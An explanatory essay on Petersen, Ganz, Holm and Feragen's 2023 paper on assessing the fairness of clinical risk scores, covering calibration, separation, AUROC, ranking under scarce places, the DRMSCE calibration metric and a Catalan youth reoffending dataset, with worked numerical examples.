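# Aasa Feragen and coauthors on assessing the fairness of clinical risk scores

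## The question the paper asks and the terms it uses

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a person will have some outcome. Doctors have long used such scores. One kind estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within the next ten years, and American guidelines recommend that doctors consult it before they start a patient on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A model can estimate these risks well for some groups of patients and badly for others. In a scoping review of clinical risk models, Rountree and colleagues (2025) found that researchers still seldom use fairness metrics, which measure such differences.

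Eike Petersen, Melanie Ganz, Sune Holm and Aasa Feragen presented their paper *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the main computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They ask what would make a risk score itself fair and how to measure that, whereas most earlier work examined whether the decisions that follow from a score are fair.

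Petersen and Feragen worked at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). Holm and Ganz worked at the University of Copenhagen, and Ganz also worked at the Neurobiology Research Unit (NRU) of Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital. Their paper belongs to a Danish project, Bias and Fairness in Medicine, which officially started on 1 April 2020. According to NRU's notice *Bias and fairness in medicine*, the Independent Research Fund Denmark awarded Feragen 2.6 million kroner for the project. DTU's *Bias and fairness in medicine* describes a plan to study bias in the diagnosis and treatment of depression through large national registries, and to work out with philosophers what fairness should mean in medicine. The law limits which models are acceptable in hiring, but the limits in healthcare are ethical, and few people would accept worse diagnosis for one part of the population because doctors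 cannot diagnose another part as well.

The conference version's abstract adds a clause stating that even fair risk scores can lead to unfair rankings of people. The preprint already contained that argument, so the revision only makes it more prominent.

### Scores, thresholds and criteria

A model takes information X about a person, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a score R. The outcome Y is 1 if the person has a heart attack or stroke and 0 otherwise, and G is the person's group. The score is meant to be close to the person's true risk, P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome given the information the model uses. True risk in this sense depends on the inputs, so the same patient may have a different true risk if a blood test is added to them.

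Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Pfohl and colleagues (2022) note that clinicians typically compare the score with a threshold when they allocate a treatment. Suppose a clinic prescribes statins to patients with scores of 0.10 or higher. A patient with a score of 0.12 gets them and a patient with 0.08 does not. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 0.07, both get them, although neither score has changed.

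The criteria in the fairness literature concern how R, Y and G relate to one another. A group's base rate is the share of its members in whom the outcome occurs:

P(Y = 1 | G = g)

Calibration by group means that the scores are correct as percentages in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every r and every g

Among people with a score of 0.12, then, 12 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men go on to have a heart attack or stroke.

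Sufficiency means that, given the score, group membership adds no information about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b), for every r and all groups a and b

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, but the reverse does not hold. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write calibration as the sufficiency formula followed by a second equality, "= r". A model that takes each patient's sex as an input and reports exactly half of everyone's true risk satisfies sufficiency but not calibration. Among patients with a score of 0.06, 12 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men fall ill. A given score therefore corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but that risk is twice the score. At the clinic with the 0.10 threshold, every patient whose true risk lies between 10 and 20 percent would go without statins.

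Separation reverses the roles of score and outcome. In the formula, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

R ⊥ G | Y

Among the people who fall ill, the scores have the same distribution in every group, and the same is true among the people who stay well. Independence is simpler:

R ⊥ G

Independence means that the scores have the same distribution in every group, whatever the outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, separation becomes equal error rates, often called equalized odds, and independence becomes equal selection rates, or demographic parity.

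One more measure describes how well a score separates people who have the outcome from people who do not. Statisticians call this discriminative ability, an unlucky name in this field, since it has nothing to do with unfair discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve. If R₁ is the score of a random person with the outcome and R₀ the score of a random person without it, then

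AUROC = P(R₁ > R₀) + ½ P(R₁ = R₀)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information about the outcome has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that halves every risk has the same AUROC as one that reports the risks correctly. *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), a paper from the same conference, argues that practitioners who use AUROC to justify their choice of risk model misunderstand how its inventors meant it to be used.

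### The COMPAS dispute

Several of these criteria became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal courts to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. According to *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, it uses information such as employment, housing, personality traits and criminal record, though not race, and returns a number from 1 to 10 that ranks the offender relative to others. Courts tend to be harsher with people who score high. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, charged the tool with racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. This complaint concerns error rates, and so separation. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people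 with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses this example to explain calibration, noting that black and white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend at comparable rates. Strictly, the reply concerns sufficiency, since a score of 7 does not mean a 70 percent probability of reoffending. The two sides' figures could both be correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, then proved that three fairness conditions of this kind cannot all hold except in highly constrained special cases.

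### Why judge the model apart from the decision

COMPAS produces a score, but much of the debate about its fairness treated it as a classifier that sorts people into high and low risk. Petersen and colleagues think this causes problems and give four reasons to assess the score separately.

The people building a model may not know which threshold will be used, or the threshold may change later. A statin model with equal error rates for men and women at a threshold of 0.10 can have quite unequal error rates at 0.07, so an assessment of its fairness at the old threshold may no longer hold if the guidelines change.

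A threshold also reflects a judgement about how to weigh unnecessary treatment against missed illness. A clinic that prescribes a drug to everyone with a risk of at least 10 percent accepts that, among patients right at the threshold, nine who would have stayed well without it will get the drug for each one who would have fallen ill. Another clinic, or a patient who dreads side effects, may weigh this differently. Any fairness measure based on the decisions depends on such a judgement, and the model's developers may not know which one is right.

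A group may get less treatment than it should because its scores are too low or because the rule that turns scores into treatment is bad, and these problems need different fixes. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening. When the model is not allowed to use race and ethnicity, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, while about 9 percent of white patients get one that does them more harm than good. Models that use race and ethnicity avoid these systematic errors, so the fault lies in the scores. Counting screening decisions alone would not have revealed this.

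Finally, there may be no rule at all, and a doctor decides after reading the score and talking to the patient. Petersen and colleagues count this as a strength of risk scores, because a probability shows the user how uncertain the prediction is and leaves room for human judgement. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, demanded such room for high-risk uses. Without a rule, there are no automatic classifications and so no error rates to compare.

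The last two reasons are stronger than the first two. Changing thresholds alone would not rule out using error rates, since one could require them to be equal at every possible threshold. Petersen and colleagues reject that requirement, which is separation of the scores, because it conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. So the reasons for assessing the score do not yet establish which fairness criterion to apply to it.

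### Similar epistemic value for every group

Petersen and colleagues start from the purpose of a risk model, which is to estimate people's true risks as accurately as possible. A score produces no benefits or harms to distribute until someone acts on it, so before then one can only compare how useful the model is for predicting true risks in each group. They call this usefulness the model's epistemic value, and they count a risk score as fair if its epistemic value is similar for all groups.

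From this they conclude that a score should have a similar degree of miscalibration and similar discriminative ability across groups. The first requirement allows some miscalibration because no real model is perfectly calibrated and measuring the error is a problem of its own. This requirement differs from sufficiency. The halved score satisfies sufficiency, but if the base rate is 6 percent among women and 10 percent among men, it understates women's risk by 3 percentage points on average and men's by 5.

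Calibration alone is not enough, because a model can be calibrated while ignoring nearly everything about the patient. Suppose a model gives every woman a risk of 0.06 and every man 0.10, the base rates for their groups. It is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but its AUROC within each is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.10, every man gets statins and no woman does, even if she has very high blood pressure. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that deliberately leaves informative data out of its scores. The scores can remain calibrated while the bank uses them to refuse loans to nearly all black applicants, much as in redlining, the old and illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

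Discriminative ability alone is not enough either. A model that gives 0.49 to everyone who will stay well and 0.51 to everyone who will fall ill separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but a patient told "51 percent" is certain to fall ill and a patient told "49 percent" is certain to stay well. If men get a good model and women get either this one or the one in the previous example, one of the requirements is met, but the women are plainly worse informed. The example supports this point even though the preprint goes too far in calling the model "maximally miscalibrated". Its scores are off by about 0.5, while those of a model that gave 1 to the healthy and 0 to the sick would be off by 1.

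But both requirements only compare groups and set no minimum for either. The model that returns only base rates would pass, because it is perfectly calibrated for women and for men and equally uninformative about both. One could also meet the requirements by making the score worse for the group it works best for, which the project's description rules out for medicine. Petersen and colleagues do not recommend this either. Where a model does badly for some group, they think more and better data from that group will often help more than changing the algorithm.

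The second requirement also doesn't fully match the purpose they start from. They define true risk relative to the model's inputs, so a model could reproduce the true risks of women and men without error and still have a lower AUROC for women, if the inputs were less informative about women. Such a model would serve the stated purpose as well as possible for both groups but still be unfair under the second requirement. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the whole process of developing a score, including the choice of what to measure about patients. The paper's discussion fits this reading, since it lists missing information that matters more for some groups as one cause of unequal performance.

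Other researchers doubt that a model's fairness consists only in its usefulness for prediction. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a handout for a talk at the same conference about a paper with Jake Stone, agrees that models should be assessed separately from decisions, but argues that they must meet a standard of "predictive justice" as well as epistemic standards. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which a violation of calibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not. Both arguments depend on how the quality of the scores affects people's welfare, a kind of consideration that Petersen and colleagues set aside when they separate the score from its use. If Loi and Heitz are right, a difference in calibration is a reason to look more closely, but whether it wrongs anyone depends on what happens to the people who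 get the scores. Scantamburlo (2024), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, reports on work that also distinguishes the people who build a model from the people who use it to make decisions, and concludes that fairness requires more than a fair model. Petersen and colleagues agree on this point, and warn against deploying a model based only on an analysis as narrow as their own.

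## Two groups with different base rates

Petersen and colleagues want a risk score to have similar calibration and discriminative ability in every group, but they do not require separation. The small constructed example below shows why. It illustrates the opening figure of their paper, whose two groups have base rates of two thirds and one third, but uses simpler numbers.

### A perfect model that violates separation

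Groups A and B have 100 people each, and the outcome is an illness. In A, 75 people have a true risk of 0.8 and 25 have a true risk of 0.2. In B it is the other way round. The model gives everyone their true risk as a score, so nobody could do better with the same information. On average, the outcomes look like this:

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fall ill | 60 | 5 | 65 |
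| A, stay well | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| B, fall ill | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| B, stay well | 5 | 60 | 65 |

The score is calibrated in both groups. Among people with a score of 0.8, 60 of 75 in A and 20 of 25 in B fall ill, which is 80 percent in each group. Among people with a score of 0.2, 5 of 25 in A and 15 of 75 in B fall ill, which is 20 percent in each group.

The AUROC is also the same. In A, it is the probability that an ill person scores 0.8 and a well person 0.2, plus half the probability of a tie:

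(60/65)(20/35) + ½ [(60/65)(15/35) + (5/65)(20/35)] = 0.747

B is a mirror image of A, with ill and well swapped and high and low scores swapped, so its AUROC is 0.747 too.

Separation still fails. Among people who fall ill, 92 percent of those in A score 0.8, compared with 57 percent in B. Among those who stay well, 43 percent in A score 0.8, compared with 8 percent in B.

### Why calibration rules out separation

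No adjustment of the scores could have avoided this. Kleinberg and colleagues give a short proof that starts from the sum of the scores in each group. If a score is calibrated, a share r of the people with score r fall ill, so the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who fall ill. In group A, the scores add up to 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 65. A group's mean score therefore equals its base rate.

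Now let x be the mean score of the people who stay well and y the mean score of those who fall ill. Separation makes x and y the same in both groups. Adding up the scores in A and then in B gives two equations:

35x + 65y = 65

65x + 35y = 35

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who stays well would need a score of 0 and everyone who falls ill a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other values of x and y would work. So a calibrated score can satisfy separation only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

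The proof uses only mean scores, so it rules out more than full separation. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate versions of the conditions can hold together only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Weakening calibration does not necessarily help. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for base rate tracking, which requires only that the groups' mean scores differ by as much as their base rates do. But *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies a weaker relative of calibration, called Spanning, that is consistent with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

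Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how large the violation must be for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole. They add the miscalibration within groups to the differences between the groups' mean scores among people with the same outcome, with weights that depend on how many people of each group are involved. The total always equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the ill and its share of the well. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.16, and A makes up 65 percent of the ill and 35 percent of the well, so the total is 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048. Because the score is calibrated in each group, the entire total comes from unequal mean scores. The ill average 0.75 in A and 0.54 in B, and the well average 0.46 in A and 0.25 in B. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can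 only turn some of that difference into miscalibration, while a more accurate model would reduce the total.

### The argument over separation

Besides the conflict with calibration, Petersen and colleagues object that separation penalises models that do exactly what a risk model should. The model in the example gets every risk right, so satisfying separation would mean replacing correct scores with incorrect ones.

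Other authors think the differences that separation detects matter morally. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if well people in one group get higher scores than well people in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial but add that it may still be important to know that a tool violates the other conditions. Elzayn and Goldin appeal to horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. By this standard, the ill people in B have a complaint, because 43 percent of them get the low score, compared with 8 percent of the ill people in A.

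In an emergency department, that complaint may concern a patient who was sent home but should have been admitted. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, studied models that predict which patients two Boston hospitals will admit. They consider both sufficiency and separation important and say the choice between them should depend on the hospital. Because they think a false discharge can do more harm than a false admission, they trained some models to lower the highest false-negative rate among groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together. The average false-negative rate across these groups fell from 14.2 to 12.5 percent at one hospital and from 10.8 to 10.2 percent at the other, while overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original models'. They did not aim for equal rates, because making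 a model worse for the groups it serves well can also equalise them.

The argument for dropping separation is convincing if the score is supposed to be a probability. The ill people in A and B are alike only in hindsight. At the time of scoring, the model cannot distinguish the 15 people in B who will fall ill despite a score of 0.2 from the 60 who will not, so it could not give the 15 a higher score without giving the 60 a wrong one. The 15 still have a complaint, but the remedy has to be better information about them or a different decision rule. Lett and colleagues' results concern false negatives, which exist only once there is a threshold.

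Recent clinical work has not settled on one answer. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) focus on calibration but say that the choice of metric depends on the intended use. *KAISEN* (2026) presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models. The tool measures demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration together, and the institution that deploys the model decides which violations are unacceptable.

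### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

The impossibility theorems do not prevent a calibrated score from supporting decisions with equal error rates. They apply when both conditions, calibration and equal error rates, concern the same thing, either the score or the decision. Readers sometimes conclude from the theorems that a calibrated score must lead to decisions with unequal error rates, which Petersen and colleagues call a misconception.

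Suppose a clinic can follow up about 100 of the 200 people. It selects a random 74 percent of the high scorers in A, all the high scorers in B, and a random 26 percent of the low scorers in B. In A, this reaches 74 percent of the 60 ill people with high scores, or 68 percent of all 65 who are ill. In B, it reaches all 20 ill people with high scores and about 4 of the 15 with low scores, or 68 percent of all 35 who are ill. The false-positive rate is 32 percent in both groups. The scores have not changed, so they are still calibrated.

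The drawback is that the clinic treats people with the same risk differently. Someone in group B with a score of 0.8 is certain of a place, while someone in group A with that score has a 74 percent chance. A score of 0.2 gives a 26 percent chance in B and none in A. The clinic also reaches only 68 ill people, whereas it would have reached 80 by taking the 100 people who score 0.8.

This bears on a dispute about what equal error rates achieve. Holm, one of the four coauthors, argued in a separate article that several of the incompatible criteria apply a single idea of fairness, the philosopher John Broome's view that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Castro and Loi (2023) objected in their reply, *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, that Broome's principle concerns the chances of actual individuals, whereas these criteria only ensure certain ratios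 in a population. In the clinic's lottery, for example, the error rates are equal, but two people with the same score have different chances of a place.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that one can sometimes build a new score that is calibrated in both groups and gives equal error rates at a single threshold, so the groups don't need separate rules. In the example, each person's new score could be the share of ill people among those in their group who got the same decision from the lottery. Selected people would score 0.80 in A and 0.54 in B, and the others 0.46 in A and 0.20 in B. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone then reproduces the lottery's decisions. But the new score is less informative, because people in A with a true risk of 0.8 and people with a true risk of 0.2 can both score 0.46.

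It also works only for some thresholds. By Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions, no calibrated score based on the information in this example could give equal error rates at a threshold of 0.6. More informative data make equal error rates possible in more cases. When they applied their method to COMPAS, it removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They acknowledge that predictive values remain unequal even when error rates are equal. In the example, 80 percent of the people selected from A are ill, but only 54 percent of those selected from B.

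### A perfect model with unequal AUROCs

A and B happen to have the same AUROC because they mirror each other. Two other groups, C and D, also have 100 people each and a perfect model, but the AUROC is 0.6 in C and 0.8 in D. In C, half the people have a true risk of 0.4 and half have 0.6. In D, half have 0.2 and half have 0.8. Both groups have a base rate of 50 percent, and the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

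AUROC depends on how widely the true risks are spread, and in C they lie close together, so the lower AUROC there is not due to a flaw in the model. This can easily happen when groups are defined by something that predicts the outcome. If age is a strong predictor, a model can use it to tell young people from old people in the whole population, but age helps much less within a group aged 70 to 75.

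Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They describe several ways groups can differ, for example in their inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings. If the model is optimal for every group, the remaining differences in performance come from differences in the distribution of the optimal risk scores.

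Feragen and coauthors therefore recommend a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. This means reweighting the whole population so that a chosen variable, such as the score, has the same distribution as in the group of interest, and then comparing performance. In the first example, 92 percent of the ill people in A score 0.8, compared with 57 percent in B. Reweighting the whole population so that a quarter of people score 0.8, as in B, also gives 57 percent, so the mix of risks explains the difference between the groups.

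A poor model can pass this check too. When the comparison controls for the score, it tests for sufficiency, and a model that gives everyone their group's base rate satisfies sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues also compare models with and without group membership as an input, which can show that a model is missing something. In American census data, race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income. Their analysis assumes the data represent the population without bias.

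Petersen and colleagues could reply with a distinction that the same four authors draw in another article from that year, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023). They separate cases where a model performs worse for a group than it could from cases where even the best possible model performs worse for that group. They trace the second problem to poorer measurements or to causes of the outcome that are missing from the model's inputs. For instance, breast tissue can obscure chest X-rays, and fluctuating hormone levels can make some diagnoses harder in women if nobody measures them. Better training on the same inputs cannot fix this, but new measurements might.

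Suppose a blood test shows that a third of the people in C assigned a risk of 0.4 actually have a risk of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and that two thirds of those assigned 0.6 have a risk of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Adding the test result as an input gives C the same distribution of risks as D and raises the AUROC for C from 0.6 to 0.8.

The reply works only if such a test exists. Petersen and colleagues say that near-equal performance will often be possible "at least in theory", but that getting there may take a long time. If the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, or to something no one can measure, no added predictor can remove it. A difference in AUROC is therefore a good reason to look for missing predictors, but not enough to call a score unfair.

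### From scores to rankings

So far the score has been judged by the information it gives. When places are scarce, a clinic may also use it to rank people and accept those ranked highest. Petersen and colleagues argue that this can be unfair even if the score itself is fair.

In the first example, the clinic takes everyone with a score of 0.8, which means 75 people from A and 25 from B. B then makes up 25 percent of the people selected but 35 percent of those who fall ill. Equal AUROCs do not prevent this, because each is calculated within one group, whereas the clinic ranks people from both groups together. Counting ties as half, a random ill person from A outranks a random well person from B with probability 0.92, but a random ill person from B outranks a random well person from A with probability only 0.57.

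As one possible standard of fair representation, Petersen and colleagues suggest that each group's share of the people selected should equal its share of the people with the outcome:

P(G = g | selected) = P(G = g | Y = 1)

Since the number of places may change, they want this to hold at every threshold in the relevant range. They define expected under-representation (EUR) to measure departures from it. At each threshold, they divide the group's share of those selected by its share of those with the outcome, and cap the result at 1. EUR is the average of these values over thresholds drawn from the scores of everyone in the test data. Despite its name, a lower EUR means greater under-representation, and 1 means that the group is never under-represented.

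In the example half of all scores are 0.8 and half are 0.2, so the two thresholds count equally. Selecting everyone at or above the threshold gives:

| Threshold | A: share selected / share of cases | B: share selected / share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75/65, counted as 1 | 25/35 = 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 50/65 = 0.77 | 50/35, counted as 1 |
| EUR | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The two results are nearly equal, which is misleading. At a threshold of 0.2 everyone gets a place, so nobody in A has lost anything, but A still has a shortfall under the measure. At a threshold of 0.8, where places are scarce, only B falls short. Averaging over the thresholds that a clinic might use would make more sense. Petersen and colleagues do this when they state the requirement, but not in the formula for EUR.

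Fair representation at every threshold conflicts with accurate risk estimates because it requires the same ratio of A to B throughout the relevant range. In this example the ratio would have to stay at 65 to 35, but with accurate scores it is 75 to 25 at the top and 50 to 50 once everyone is included. True risks rarely produce a constant ratio, and when they don't, fair representation requires changing the scores or no longer ranking by them. To fill 100 places in the ratio 65 to 35, the clinic would have to pass over 10 people in A with a risk of 0.8 and take 10 people in B with a risk of 0.2 instead.

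| Rule for 100 places | From A | From B | Ill people reached | Share of A's ill | Share of B's ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 75 | 25 | 80 | 92% | 57% |
| Fair representation | 65 | 35 | 74 | 80% | 63% |
| Equal error rates | 55.5 | 44.5 | 68 | 68% | 68% |

A ranking can go wrong even when base rates are equal. If C and D compete for 50 places, all the places go to the 50 people with a score of 0.8, who are all in D, although half of the people who will fall ill are in C. Petersen and colleagues see a similar pattern in their depression data. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, analyse such cases, in which a model can identify more high-risk people in one group than in another. They find that a common remedy, giving ill people in each group the same chance of selection, can send most places to the group where the model identifies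 fewer high-risk people when base rates are equal. In this example, it would give about 29 of the 50 places to C and reach 34 ill people instead of 40. In extreme cases, nearly all places go to a group in which the model can barely tell high-risk people from others, and the number of ill people reached can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best allocation would reach. As a compromise, they propose an adapted form of proportional fairness, which bounds this loss.

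Petersen and colleagues do not say which allocation is right, but they suggest it might be better to give users both the estimated risk and a separate suggested ranking, so that a clinic can adjust who comes first without telling any patient a false risk.

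## Measuring fairness in groups of different sizes

The examples so far took everyone's true risk as given. In practice, a hospital has only scores and outcomes, and must use them to estimate how well calibrated a model is for each group. The usual estimates of calibration error come out higher in small groups even if the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. Minorities are often small groups in the data, so a comparison that ignores this can suggest unfairness where there is none.

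### Why small groups look worse

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, analysts sort people into bins by score, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, they measure the gap between the average score and the share of people who have the outcome. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of people in each bin.

Suppose 10 people score 0.5 and each has a true risk of 50 percent. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that exactly 5 of them fall ill is only about 25 percent. In every other case, there is a gap between the score and the share who fall ill. The ECE uses the absolute size of this gap, so gaps above and below do not cancel out. The average gap is 0.12 with 10 people in the bin and 0.013 with 1,000. A group with 10 people per bin therefore looks almost ten times as badly calibrated as a group with 1,000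 per bin, although the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

The amount of noise also depends on the risk. In a bin of 100 people, the average gap is 0.040 if everyone's risk is 50 percent, but 0.017 if it is 5 percent. Even groups of the same size can get different values because their base rates differ.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulated data that resembled the output of common neural networks. They found that the ordinary ECE is most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Chance can only increase the measured gap when the real gap is zero, but when the real gap is large, chance increases the measured gap in some samples and decreases it in others, which mostly evens out.

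### Three demands on a metric

Petersen and colleagues set three requirements for metrics that compare groups. One is that a calibration metric should not depend on discriminative ability, or vice versa. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes, does not meet this requirement because it combines the two. The perfect model for groups C and D has a Brier score of 0.24 in C and 0.16 in D, but these values alone don't show whether the scores in C are wrong or just less spread out.

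The expected value of a metric should also not depend on the size of the test sample, which rules out the ordinary ECE. And the metric should allow comparisons between groups with different base rates. The area under the precision-recall curve, a common alternative to AUROC when the outcome is rare, does not. For an uninformative score, this area equals the base rate, so in the statin example it would be 0.06 for women and 0.10 for men.

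Petersen and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure of discriminative ability because it largely meets these demands, although it depends on how widely the true risks are spread. For rare outcomes they use the area under the precision-recall-gain curve (AUPRG), which rescales precision and recall to account for the group's base rate.

### How DRMSCE works

For calibration they combine two existing methods into a metric they call DRMSCE, the debiased root mean square calibration error. The correction for noise comes from Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, who took it over from meteorology. The calculation goes as follows:

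1. Sort the group's members by score and divide them into bins with equal numbers of people.
2. In each bin, square the gap between the average score and the share of people who have the outcome.
3. Subtract an estimate of the squared gap that chance alone would produce.
4. Average the results over the bins, weighted by size, and take the square root.

If bin b contains n_b of the group's n members, with average score r̄_b and a share ȳ_b who have the outcome, the formula is:

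DRMSCE² = Σ_b (n_b / n) × [ (r̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1) ]

The metric uses squared gaps because the effect of chance on them is easy to calculate. If everyone in a bin has a risk of p, chance adds p(1 − p)/n_b to the expected squared gap, and the subtracted term has exactly this expected value. Suppose 7 of the 10 people who score 0.5 fall ill. The squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, which leaves 0.017. If 6 fall ill, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.027, so the result is negative. For a perfect score, the results average zero over all possible outcomes, as they should.

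Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of people needed for a good estimate, which then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins rather than the number of bins itself.

The number of bins still matters. If a model overestimates risk for some people in a bin and underestimates it for others, the errors cancel and the bin appears well calibrated. Kumar and colleagues show that for any fixed set of bins, a model can have a true calibration error of at least 0.49 and a binned error of zero. Wide bins can therefore hide errors, while narrow bins contain few people and give noisy results.

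Roelofs and colleagues had proposed choosing the number of bins by raising it by one until the share of people with the outcome falls from one bin to the next, then using the last number before this happens. Petersen and colleagues use a faster version of this search and require at least 10 people in each bin.

The rule assumes that risk rises with the score, so it treats any dip in the curve as noise. If a model ranks some members of a group in the wrong order, the search may stop early and the wide bins may hide the problem. The minimum of 10 people per bin also limits a group of 100 to 10 bins, while a group of 10,000 could have up to 1,000. DRMSCE may therefore miss errors in a small group that it would detect in a large one.

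### Testing the metric on simulated data

Petersen and colleagues tested several metrics on artificial data for which they knew the true error. They drew scores uniformly between 0 and 1. In one scenario, the true risk equalled the score R, so calibration was perfect. In the other, the true risk was R², so someone with a score of 0.5 had a risk of 0.25. The average absolute error in that scenario was 0.17 and the root mean square error was 0.18. They repeated each experiment 100 times for samples of different sizes.

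The ordinary ECE and a variant, adaptive calibration error (ACE), both fixed at 15 bins, did worst, especially in small samples and when calibration was perfect. A rough calculation puts the average ECE under perfect calibration at about 0.12 in a sample of 100 and 0.012 in a sample of 10,000. Subtracting the noise and searching for the number of bins each helped. DRMSCE, which does both, came closest to the true calibration error.

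The corrected metric is still biased, although the paper's discussion lists it among "sample size-unbiased metrics". A negative total has no real square root, and if the program replaces it with zero, negative results can no longer offset positive ones. For a single bin of 10 people with a perfect score of 0.5, the average error is then 0.06, compared with 0.12 before the correction. With 1,000 people, it is 0.005 instead of 0.013. The abstract claims only that the metric is less biased than earlier ones, which is accurate.

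### Intervals and plots instead of significance tests

An unbiased metric can still be far off in any one sample, so Petersen and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. If a group has 100 people in the test set, for example, they draw 100 people from it at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and calculate the metric for this new sample. They do this 200 times for each group and report the median and the range containing the middle 95 percent of the values.

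Feragen and coauthors think an expert in the field has to decide how large a difference between groups is a problem and how certain one must be about it. They therefore give the expert an interval for each group, rather than a difference, a ratio or a p-value, and don't test whether differences are statistically significant.

Feragen and coauthors also pair every metric with a plot. For calibration, they use a smoothed curve of observed risk against score, and for discriminative ability, the ROC or precision-recall-gain curve. Another plot shows how well each group is represented at every threshold, and EUR summarizes this in one number. The calibration curve is particularly important because DRMSCE does not distinguish overestimates of risk from underestimates. If a model used to prescribe statins puts every woman's risk 5 points too low and every man's 5 points too high, both groups have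 the same DRMSCE, but only the women may miss treatment as a result.

Separate intervals for each group are easy to misread. Suppose the AUROC is 0.62 in one group and 0.78 in another, each with a margin of 0.10. The intervals overlap, so a reader may conclude that the groups could be equal. But if the groups are independent, the margin for the difference is only about 0.14, and the difference of 0.16 is larger than that. Reporting an interval for the difference would help prevent this misreading, and an expert could still decide whether the difference matters.

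In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) use significance tests to audit skin cancer models. They train further models on one part of the data to predict where the risk scores are wrong, then test those predictions on the rest. This can reveal miscalibration in groups that nobody listed in advance. But the test only shows that at least one group is miscalibrated, so they need a further analysis to find out which patient characteristics are involved.

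### Young offenders in Catalonia

The first real dataset in the paper comes from the Catalan Department of Justice. It covers young people who took part in an educational programme after a conviction, and the model predicts whether they will reoffend within five years of completing the programme. The inputs include age, sex, area of origin, province, earlier criminal records, the type of crime and the type of programme. There are 4,652 records, and 34 percent of the young people reoffended.

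Petersen and colleagues used 70 percent of the records to train the model, 10 percent to calibrate it and 20 percent, about 930 records, to test it. They formed groups by sex, age, area of origin, province of residence and combinations of these, and kept the 41 groups with at least 100 people in the test set.

Overall, the model performed reasonably well given its limited information, with an AUROC above 0.7 and a DRMSCE below 0.05. But in the small groups, the intervals were so wide that Petersen and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to tell whether the model was fair.

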